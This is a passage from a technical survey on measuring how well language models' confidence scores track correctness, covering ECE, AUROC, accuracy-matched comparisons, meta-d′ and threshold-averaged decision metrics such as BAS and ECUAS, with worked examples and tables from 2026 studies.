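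Kim and Kang found the same effect when they changed the grading rule and kept the confidence scores fixed. When the model was given only the question, the strict rule lowered accuracy, bringing it closer to the token probabilities, which were mostly too low, and further from the stated confidences, which were too high. This shifted the difference in ECE between the methods by 0.181 in favour of token probability, but changed the difference in AUROC by only 0.033.

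Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, had two models exchange their reasoning and then combined their confidence scores. The combined scores ranked answers better than a single model's confidence after an ordinary debate, but had a worse ECE. The formula for combining them treated the two models as independent evidence, although models partly repeat each other after a debate.

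Elahi and colleagues therefore scaled down the combined evidence by a single number fitted on held-out answers. This lowered average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 for scores from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 for scores the models stated. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve changed by at most 0.0015. An evaluator who used ECE alone would have rejected the method that ranked answers better, because of a calibration error that one fitted number cut by almost half.

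Scores can also have a good ECE because they carry little information. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scored true and false statements in eight languages instead of a model's own answers. Its method compares how likely a model finds a statement when told that it is factual and when told that it is not. English had the worst ECE (0.158) but the best AUROC (0.778), while Hindi had the best ECE (0.060) but the worst AUROC (0.581). The statements were translations of one another, so the share of true ones was the same in every language. The Hindi scores stayed close to 0.5, which is nearly right on average when half of the statements are true.

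Some methods separate true statements from false ones poorly, which is a bigger problem than confidence that is too high or too low overall. Srey and colleagues also tested the probability of the statement itself, which had a better average ECE than a version of the true/false check (0.129 against 0.206). But its AUROC was only 0.567, against 0.694 for the check, and rescaling can't close that gap.

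Token probability after a bare question has the same problem in Kim and Kang's study. They recalibrated the scores from each prompt separately with isotonic regression, which largely removes differences in level, but the Brier score was still 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. The answers and labels were the same, so most of the remaining difference must come from how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The level also has to be corrected for each prompt. When they applied a recalibration map fitted to one prompt's scores to the other's, the Brier score was 0.124 to 0.149 worse than with the matching map.

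## Comparing confidence across models of different accuracy

Two models answering the same questions usually differ in accuracy, which affects each metric differently. ECE often improves with accuracy even if the confidence scores are no more informative. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, but it does depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. AURC and most of its corrected forms also depend partly on accuracy. A gap between two models on any of these metrics may therefore have little to do with how well each model's confidence tracks whether its answers are correct.

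### How accuracy changes ECE

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95. One gets 90% of the answers right and the other 70%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.25, although neither model's scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With a constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$, ECE is $|a - q|$, so higher accuracy lowers ECE while the model is overconfident and raises it once the model is underconfident.

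Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this argument to scores that vary. They consider two models whose right answers have the same distribution of confidence, with mean $\mu_1$, and whose wrong answers also share a distribution, with mean $\mu_0$. Only their accuracy differs. If both models are overconfident in every bin, ECE is again average confidence minus accuracy, which comes to

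$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,\bigl[1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\bigr].$$

Kim and Kang's averages for stated confidence are 0.913 for right answers and 0.813 for wrong ones, which makes the factor in square brackets 0.9. A model that is 10 percentage points more accurate therefore has an ECE 0.09 lower but the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers.

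The more accurate model's lower ECE still benefits users, because a stated confidence of 95% misleads them less if the model is right 90% of the time than if it is right 70% of the time. But the lower ECE is poor evidence that this model is better at recognising its own mistakes.

### How the mix of questions changes AUROC

The earlier example of calibrated scores, half at 0.9 and half at 0.5, had an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.738. Now suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with a confidence of 0.75 and half with 0.65, and both values are again perfectly calibrated. At 0.75 there are 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and at 0.65 there are 65 and 35. Accuracy is still 70% and ECE is still 0, but

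$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{75 \times 35 + \tfrac{1}{2}(75 \times 25 + 65 \times 35)}{140 \times 60} = 0.560.$$

When the questions in a test vary little in difficulty, even accurate probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly. A model can therefore get a lower AUROC on one test than on another without being any worse at estimating its chance of being right.

The simulation by Xia and colleagues showed that a high AUROC may come only from recognising hard questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example in which ten responses to an easy question all get a confidence score of 1, and nine are right, while ten responses to a hard question all get a score of 0, and one is right. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. The paper therefore computes AUROC within each question that has both right and wrong responses and averages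 the results. It separately checks whether the scores rank questions by how often the model gets them right.

Which model looks better can also depend on the subject matter. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUROC by subject area for 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. DeepSeek V3.2 has a higher AUROC than Claude Opus 4.1 over all questions (0.734 against 0.708). However, Opus 4.1 scores higher on applied subjects (0.838 against 0.713) and lower on factual questions (0.615 against 0.769). A test with more applied questions could reverse the overall order, although the figures for single areas are less certain because they rest on fewer wrong answers.

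### Three ways to match accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested how much accuracy affects ECE comparisons like those in published papers. They used eight pairs of open model configurations on five question sets. Three pairs differed in size, such as Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and five compared a model with itself under more and less reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so more accurate models tended to have lower ECE. We can't tell from the correlation how much of this is the mechanical effect and how much comes from better confidence scores.

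To separate the two, Yang and colleagues compare models in three further ways:

- **Instance alignment** keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The median share of questions kept was 78%.
- **Distribution alignment** keeps every answer but reweights the right and wrong answers of the more accurate model until its accuracy equals the other's.
- **Candidate alignment** pools the answers of both models and has each model score every answer in the pool.

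For stated confidence on TriviaQA, the two Qwen2.5 models had these results:

| Comparison | 7B model (41.4% accurate) | 72B model (71.7% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on all its own answers | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance alignment | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution alignment | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate alignment | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model's advantage disappears under instance alignment and reverses under distribution alignment, but it remains when both models judge the same answers.

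Yang and colleagues made 720 such comparisons. They measured confidence by stated confidence, a true/false check and agreement among ten samples, and scored each measure with ECE and the Brier score. In 265 comparisons (37%), the matched comparison favoured a different model from the raw one. Depending on the setting, this rate ranged from 0% to 53% in comparisons between model sizes and reached 65% in comparisons between amounts of reasoning. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points.

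Some of these reversals could be due to chance. When the researchers resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95% of the resamples. For ECE, at least one of the three alignments reversed the ranking in 86 of 120 cases (72%). Each case had three chances to reverse, and the count falls to 31 (26%) if both the raw and the matched gap must be clearly different from zero.

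### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default, but it can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0. To match it to a model with 60% accuracy, the method weights each right answer by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and each wrong answer by 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted accuracy falls to 0.60 while the average confidence stays at 0.90, so ECE rises to 0.30.

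If the less accurate model always states 75%, its ECE is 0.15. The raw comparison correctly shows that the first model's confidence is closer to its accuracy, but the reweighted comparison reverses the ranking. The same problem affects scores that vary, because these weights divide the odds of being right by six at every confidence level. Calibrated answers at 50% would count as right only 14% of the time after reweighting.

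Yang and colleagues take their justification from causal inference, where researchers reweight two groups to balance a characteristic that would otherwise distort the comparison. They treat the choice of model as the treatment, correctness as the characteristic to balance, and calibration error as the outcome. One of their assumptions is that the distributions of confidence for right answers and for wrong answers each stay comparable when accuracy changes.

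In the example, this means the model would still state 90% confidence every time on questions hard enough to lower its accuracy to 60%. If so, 0.30 is a reasonable forecast of its ECE on those questions. But a model that lowers its confidence on harder questions, as a well-calibrated model should, violates the assumption. The analogy is also weak because researchers normally balance characteristics that the treatment can't affect, such as a patient's age, whereas correctness depends on which model answers and is part of the definition of calibration.

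Instance alignment also selects answers by correctness. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Suppose also that the second model misses every question the first one misses. Both models are then right on 60% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%. Alignment keeps only these questions, so each model's accuracy on them is 6/7, or 0.857. The first model's ECE on the retained questions is 0.043 and the second's is 0.257, although both models are perfectly calibrated on the full set.

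The two methods agreed on whether to reverse the raw ECE ranking in 79% of cases. Both select or weight by correctness, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Candidate alignment avoids this problem but changes the task, because a model may judge another model's answers differently from its own.

### English and African languages

Matching accuracy causes a different problem for AUROC because it can change which questions remain. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, studied this on AfriMMLU, which has 500 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. The main analysis covers seven open models and uses the probability of the chosen option letter as the confidence score. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was about half as high.

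As a control, Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until English accuracy matched African accuracy. The AUROC gap stayed at about 0.22, which ruled out the lower share of right answers as its direct cause. This result is expected from the definition of AUROC, because random removal doesn't change the typical scores of right and wrong answers.

The result was very different when Grimbly chose English questions by difficulty. One difficulty score was the error rate of up to 5,226 other models on a public leaderboard, and a second used the errors of the other models in the study. The table gives African minus English AUROC, so negative values favour English:

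| English questions in the comparison | Difficulty from leaderboard models | Difficulty from the study's other models |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| Harder half | −0.084 | −0.059 |
| Hardest tenth | +0.060 | +0.202 |
| Hardest questions, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.062 |
| All questions, weighted towards hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 |
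| Hardest fifth, same questions in both languages | −0.063 | +0.002 |
| Ten difficulty groups, weighted equally | −0.191 | −0.157 |
| Ten groups, weighted by right–wrong pairs in English | −0.158 | −0.116 |
| Ten groups, weighted by right–wrong pairs in African languages | −0.196 | −0.168 |

Matching accuracy brings the gap close to zero because English confidence also ranks the hardest questions poorly. On the hardest tenth of questions by leaderboard score, English AUROC is only 0.54. An evaluator who reported only the accuracy-matched comparison might conclude that confidence works equally well in both settings, even though it works much better in English on the full test.

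The last three rows compare the languages within groups of questions of similar difficulty in English, then average the results. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remains. But the models still answered the questions in African languages less accurately in almost every group, by 46 to 56 percentage points in the easiest four groups under the leaderboard score. Groups with larger gaps in accuracy also had larger gaps in AUROC, with a correlation of 0.86. Grimbly therefore can't show whether the remaining gap reflects worse confidence scores or questions that are harder for the model in an African language.

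The choice of English questions also changed whether the models appeared better calibrated in English or in the African languages. On all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. When the English set included only hard questions that matched on accuracy, ECE was 0.09 lower in the African languages, because the models answered many of the hard English questions confidently and wrongly.

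A larger model doesn't necessarily narrow the AUROC gap between English and the African languages. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B, AUROC rose from 0.818 to 0.895 in English and from 0.575 to 0.631 in the African languages. Accuracy rose by 13 points in English but only 5 in the African languages. Across 287 pairings of model and language, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, by about 0.06 for every 10 points. This is compatible with the random-discard result. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers itself, but the knowledge that makes a model more accurate may also help it distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

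Grimbly also estimated how many questions in African languages a model could answer if it started with those it was most confident about and kept its error rate no higher than in English. It could answer only 7.6% of them (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). A perfect ranking of the same answers would allow 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Both figures use a threshold chosen with hindsight, so a deployed system would probably do somewhat worse.

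Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language, lowered ECE on African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. The share of questions the models could answer stayed at 7.5% on the held-out half of the data, because scaling kept the answers in the same order of confidence. Machine-translating the questions into English helped a little more. In a separate comparison at equal English difficulty, translation reduced the AUROC gap from 0.18 to 0.14.

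### Comparing confidence with task skill

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare people who differ in skill. They call answering the type-1 task and rating confidence the type-2 task, so their *type-2 AUROC* is the AUROC used here. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that type-2 AUROC should be compared with the value that skill at the type-1 task would predict.

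Skill is measured by *d′* ("d prime"), which applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Let the hit rate be the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. Then

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a $d'$ of 2.

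The underlying theory assumes that each review produces internal evidence, which the model compares with a cut-off. The evidence follows one normal distribution for positive reviews and another with the same spread for negative reviews, and $d'$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off.

This predicts an AUROC for every level of skill. Assume that the cut-off lies midway between the two means, and give each answer's evidence a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. These signed values have a mean of $d'/2$ and a standard deviation of 1. For two random answers, their sum is positive if both are right, or if only one is right and it has the higher confidence. With accuracy $p = \Phi(d'/2)$, this gives

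$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\text{AUROC}.$$

| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Under this theory, a model with 84% accuracy can reach an AUROC of at most 0.80, but that score would be mediocre for a model with 93% accuracy.

*Meta-d′* is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model with a $d'$ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.66, its meta-$d'$ is about 1. The ratio meta-$d'/d'$, called the *M-ratio* or *metacognitive efficiency*, is then 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. In practice, researchers fit meta-$d'$ to the whole pattern of ratings, which also accounts for coarse rating scales.

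Servajean and Servajean tested three models with confidence ratings from 1 to 5. The tasks were to classify film reviews, to tell spoken from written sentences, and to detect whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence. Each model had 20,000 trials on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others:

| Task | Model | $d'$ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.874 | 0.86 |
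| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.805 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.852 | 0.90 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.726 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.629 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.668 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.772 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.565 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.546 | 0.69 |

The M-ratio matters most in comparisons across tasks. GPT-5's AUROC drops from 0.874 on film reviews to 0.726 on spoken and written sentences, but its M-ratio hardly changes. By this measure, its confidence ranks answers less well on the second task mainly because the task is harder for it. Within a single task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly lead to the same conclusions about the models.

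AUROC and M-ratio can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on film reviews has a better AUROC than Mistral on spoken and written sentences (0.805 against 0.668), but a worse M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Someone who wants to filter out wrong answers would still get more help from DeepSeek's confidence scores on film reviews. The lower M-ratio only indicates that those scores could have been better given the information DeepSeek had.

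The method relies on the strong assumptions that the evidence is roughly normal with equal spread for both kinds of item, and that confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer. If the model gains further information before it rates its confidence, the M-ratio can exceed 1. Servajean and Servajean cite recent work that challenges the belief that the M-ratio is fully independent of skill and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

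### Where the ratio fits poorly

Most language model benchmarks don't use questions with two fixed answers. A free-form question such as "Who painted this?" has no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to compute $d'$. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and calculate $d'$ from confidence. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) objects that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so the M-ratio (meta-$d'$/$d'$) no longer compares confidence with task skill. Cacioli withdrew M-ratio results from an earlier version of the paper for this reason.

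Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, use a mapping of this kind. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics problems, with stated confidence from 0 to 100. Their average results were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
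| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The M-ratio ranks the six models in the same order as AUROC. Dividing each model's reported meta-$d'$ by its M-ratio gives a $d'$ between about 1.9 and 2.0 for all six, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. The ratio therefore adjusts very little for differences in skill, and Dai and Wang's values aren't comparable with those from two-option tasks.

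For free-form answers, Cacioli proposes an alternative from information theory. It divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

$$\text{normalised information} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The invented method Flat would score 0, and Separating would score 1. The measure doesn't assume normal distributions, but it depends on the mix of questions. Of the two sets of calibrated scores with 70% accuracy, the set with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.17, and the set with scores of 0.75 and 0.65 gets 0.01.

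Cacioli applied it to the token probabilities of four open models on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Llama-3-8B-Base had the lowest accuracy (47.8%) and the most informative confidence (0.300), while Gemma-2-9B had the highest accuracy (62.7%) and the least informative confidence (0.151). When each model answered only the half of the questions it was more confident about, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama and 17 for Gemma. Gemma was still more accurate, at 80.1% against 74.0%. AUROC ranked the four models in the same order as the new measure, so it would have led to the same conclusions.

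A grading error largely explains why an earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that more accurate models always had less informative confidence. The automatic grader often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, which penalized the wordiest models most. Correcting the error raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and moved its confidence from most informative to third of the four models. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0 on Natural Questions, and Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relationship.

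Even a two-option task can be too small to estimate the M-ratio reliably. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in invented medical cases. The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a definite answer, and its AUROC was 0.876. It made only seven errors, five of them on one type of case. Nazzal treats the M-ratio as exploratory because the test was small and the model made no errors on many types of case.

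### What to hold fixed

Evaluators should compare confidence methods on the same set of answers wherever possible. Accuracy, question difficulty and grading errors are then the same for every method, so differences in ECE and AUROC come from the confidence scores.

Comparing confidence methods requires some care when each has its own prompt, because the prompts can lead to different answers. In Grimbly's study, the prompts for stated confidence and token probability led to the same choice on only 73% of the African questions. The expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.132 higher than that of token probability, and 0.105 higher on the questions where the choices agreed. Those questions may be easier than the rest, so it is better to store one answer to each question and have every method score that answer.

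Because two models rarely give identical answers, evaluators who want to know which one judges answers better can have both score a shared pool, as in candidate alignment. To learn how well each model's confidence works on its own answers, they should give both models the same questions and report accuracy next to ECE and AUROC. They should also describe the mix of questions, preferably with AUROC for each subject or difficulty level. Grimbly recommends reporting any difficulty-adjusted gap alongside the raw gap and naming the questions and difficulty score used for the adjustment.

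## Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

ECE and AUROC don't depend on what a user does with the confidence scores. Another approach is to assume a decision, usually whether to answer or abstain, and score a confidence method by how well the resulting decisions turn out. These metrics depend on both calibration and ranking, but the evaluator has to specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

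### When it pays to answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is at least 0 exactly when $p \ge t$. So the system should answer when the probability of being correct is at least $t$. This is *Chow's rule*. Estienne and colleagues trace the approach to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. A higher $t$ means that mistakes cost more: 1 point at $t=0.5$, 4 points at 0.8 and 19 points at 0.95. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes proposed evaluations of language models that announce the penalty in advance, with thresholds such as 0.75 and 0.9.

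Nobody knows the true $p$, so the system uses the confidence score in its place and answers when the score is at least $t$. The table applies this rule to the ten answers of the running example, six of which are right. Flat scores every answer 0.60, while Separating scores the right ones 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.90. The last two columns are for a user who doesn't treat the scores as probabilities and instead uses labelled answers to pick the best cut-off.

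| $t$ | Cost of an error | Flat, face value | Separating, face value | Flat, tuned | Separating, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

At $t=0.8$, Separating gives all ten answers, because even its wrong ones score 0.90. The six right answers earn 6 points and the four wrong ones lose 16, so the average is −1.0 per question. Flat abstains on every question and earns 0. At $t=0.95$, the threshold happens to fall between Separating's two scores, so Separating gives only its right answers.

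The tuned user always gets 0.6 from Separating by placing the cut-off anywhere between 0.90 and 0.99. This user needs only the ranking, so Separating's poor calibration does no harm. Calibration matters to someone who works out $t$ from the costs and applies it directly to the scores. Tuning doesn't help with Flat, since its scores are already calibrated and can't be used to tell the answers apart.

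Like recalibration, tuning requires labelled answers that resemble the ones in use. Terven and colleagues fitted their calibration on TriviaQA and then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Their trained selector still beat the model's own calibrated confidence there, but its average score was below 0, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A system can earn a positive score at a threshold $t$ only if the share of its released answers that are right is greater than $t$.

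The calculation also assumes that software compares the score with $t$, and the result can differ if the model decides whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty in the prompt and compares each model's choices with the best policy given its stated confidence. Stated confidence stays nearly flat as the penalty rises, which is reasonable because the penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But the models still answer when their stated confidence implies that they should abstain.

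### Averaging over thresholds

An evaluator often doesn't know which $t$ users will need. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight. They call the result the *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS). An answer with confidence $s$ goes out at every threshold up to $s$ and earns 0 at the rest, so a correct answer contributes

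$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s$$

and a wrong one contributes

$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

BAS is the average contribution over all questions, and higher is better. Always abstaining scores 0. A wrong answer contributes −0.32 at a confidence of 0.60, −1.40 at 0.90 and −3.62 at 0.99, and its contribution falls without limit as confidence approaches 1.

Flat's BAS is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × (−0.316) = 0.233. Separating's is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × (−1.403) = 0.033, because the penalties for its four confident errors nearly cancel the credit for its six right answers. If recalibration moved its scores to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, Separating's BAS would rise to 0.6. A tuned cut-off would give the same result, which is the highest BAS any method can reach with six right answers out of ten.

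BAS is a proper scoring rule. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected contribution is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $1-(1-p)/(1-s)$, which is 0 only at $s=p$, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected score.

However, BAS penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than underconfidence. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with one right and one wrong answer. The Brier score is 0.50 whether both answers get a confidence of 0.999 or both get 0.001. *Log loss*, a proper scoring rule that takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also the same in both cases. BAS is −2.45 when both get 0.999 and about 0 when both get 0.001. An underconfident right answer only misses out on points, but an overconfident error can lose an unlimited number. BAS and log loss still agreed closely in their experiments,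 because the models were overconfident far more often than underconfident.

### What the BAS benchmark found

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models for an answer and a stated confidence on medical exam questions (MedQA), competition mathematics problems (AIME), and short factual questions that models often get wrong (SimpleQA). Every model's BAS was positive on MedQA, from 0.39 to 0.76, and negative on SimpleQA. Averaged over thresholds, a user who trusted the stated confidence on SimpleQA would have done better by ignoring the models.

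Two models with almost the same results by the usual metrics were far apart on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

Both models often state high confidence, but Llama 3.3 states confidence very close to 100% on more of its wrong answers. The difference between 95% and 100% hardly affects ECE, but it has a large effect on BAS. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999 because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, so an error stated at 100% contributes −8.2, compared with −2.0 for an error at 95%. With a cap of 0.99, the error stated at 100% would contribute −3.6.

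They attribute such gaps to rare, highly overconfident errors, but these errors can't be rare here. An error at 100% confidence loses at most 8.2 points more than any other error, so Llama 3.3 would need such errors on about a fifth of questions to fall 1.71 points behind. The gap therefore reflects a common behavior of the model and is unlikely to come from a few questions.

The AIME results are more fragile. Grok-3 Mini had higher accuracy than GPT-oss (85% against 75%), a slightly better ECE (0.059 against 0.072) and the same AURC (0.05), but a lower BAS (0.48 against 0.57). The two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so a single error at 100% confidence lowers the average BAS by 0.14, which is more than the 0.09 gap between the models. The reported margins of error, 0.44 and 0.22, are also much larger than that gap.

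Wu and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the SimpleQA scores of five models. In the first, they asked each model for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and kept the most probable. In the second, they used isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 separate questions, to adjust the confidence that the models state when asked directly.

| Model | BAS, asked directly | BAS, three candidates | BAS after isotonic regression |
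|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 |

Asking for three candidates left accuracy and AURC largely unchanged, so most of the gain came from lower confidence. Having the model reflect on its answer in a second step helped GPT-4o-mini (−0.94) but slightly hurt Grok-3 Mini (−0.92).

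After isotonic regression, Llama 3.3 had an ECE of only 0.015, but its BAS was just 0.024. A model with 19.4% accuracy that gives 19.4% confidence for every answer would score 0.020, and one that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would score 0.194. Recalibration made the confidence scores safe to act on, but they still contained almost no information about which answers were right. The AURC of 0.75 was also only slightly better than the score of about 0.81 expected from random confidence scores.

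Recalibration needed little data. For GPT-oss-120B, 50 labelled answers brought BAS to about 0, while with ten it was still −0.072.

### A family of metrics with a setting for the costs

Estienne and colleagues assign costs instead of rewards: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $\gamma$ for an abstention. Answering is then better than abstaining when the probability of error is at most $\gamma$, which is Chow's rule with $t = 1-\gamma$. They average the cost over $\gamma$ with weight $(n+1)\gamma^{n-1}$, where the evaluator chooses $n$. This gives a family of metrics called $\text{ECUAS}_n$ ("expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems"), for which lower values are better.

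Take an answer with confidence $s$ to a question with many possible answers. For every $\gamma$ below $1-s$ the system abstains and pays $\gamma$, which adds up to

$$\int_0^{1-s}(n+1)\,\gamma^{n}\,d\gamma = (1-s)^{n+1}.$$

For every $\gamma$ from $1-s$ to 1 the system gives the answer, and pays 1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore costs an additional

$$\int_{1-s}^{1}(n+1)\,\gamma^{n-1}\,d\gamma = \frac{n+1}{n}\bigl[1-(1-s)^n\bigr].$$

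With $n=1$, the penalty is $(1-s)^2$ for a right answer and $(1-s)^2+2s = 1+s^2$ for a wrong one. These are the squared errors of the Brier score, plus 1 for each wrong answer, so $\text{ECUAS}_1$ is the Brier score of the confidence plus the error rate. It is 0.640 for Flat and 0.724 for Separating. When two confidence methods score the same answers, $\text{ECUAS}_1$ ranks them as the Brier score does.

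With $n=0$, the additional penalty for a wrong answer becomes $-\ln(1-s)$. The total penalty is then $1-s$ for a right answer and $1-s-\ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one. Both are 1 minus the corresponding contribution to BAS, so $\text{ECUAS}_0$ equals 1 − BAS, even though two groups of researchers derived the metrics from different starting points.

The setting $n$ controls which abstention penalties count most. At $n=0$, much of the weight falls on small values of the abstention penalty $\gamma$, where a user would accept only very confident answers. As $n$ grows, the weight moves to abstention penalties nearly as large as the penalty for an error, so the system answers almost everything and the metric approaches the plain error rate. The penalty for an error stated with 100% confidence is unbounded at $n=0$, 2 at $n=1$, and barely more than 1 at $n=128$, the largest value in the paper's experiments.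 The paper recommends $n=0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

Estienne and colleagues criticise AURC because it doesn't reward scores that users can read as probabilities. But they concede that their own metrics may not suit a user who sets the cut-off empirically and doesn't need such scores. For example, $\text{ECUAS}_0$ and $\text{ECUAS}_1$ both rank Separating below Flat, but a user who tunes the cut-off earns at least three times as much from Separating at every threshold in the table above.

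### How much the weighting decides

Even when every threshold gets equal weight, the result depends on the scale of the payoffs. Terven and colleagues use $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are the earlier payoffs multiplied by $1-t$, so at any single threshold they lead to the same decisions and favour the same method. Averaging them over all thresholds, however, gives half of $1-\text{ECUAS}_1$ instead of BAS, and the logarithm disappears. Chow's rule does not determine whether to use the earlier scale, which fixes the value of a right answer and lets the penalty for an error grow without limit, or the new one, which fixes the difference between the payoffs for right and wrong answers at 1.

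The next table applies several weightings to the running example, all with the original payoffs:

| Weight on threshold $t$ | Flat | Separating |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (BAS) | 0.233 | 0.033 |
| $2(1-t)$, which gives $1-\text{ECUAS}_1$ | 0.360 | 0.276 |
| $3t^2$ | 0.052 | −0.323 |
| Equal from 0.9 to 1, none below | 0 | 0.540 |

Wu and colleagues suggest the third weighting for safety-critical uses. It makes Separating look even worse, because errors at 0.90 incur very large losses for thresholds just below 0.90. If all users have thresholds above 0.9, however, Separating is far better than Flat. "High stakes" is therefore too vague to determine the weighting.

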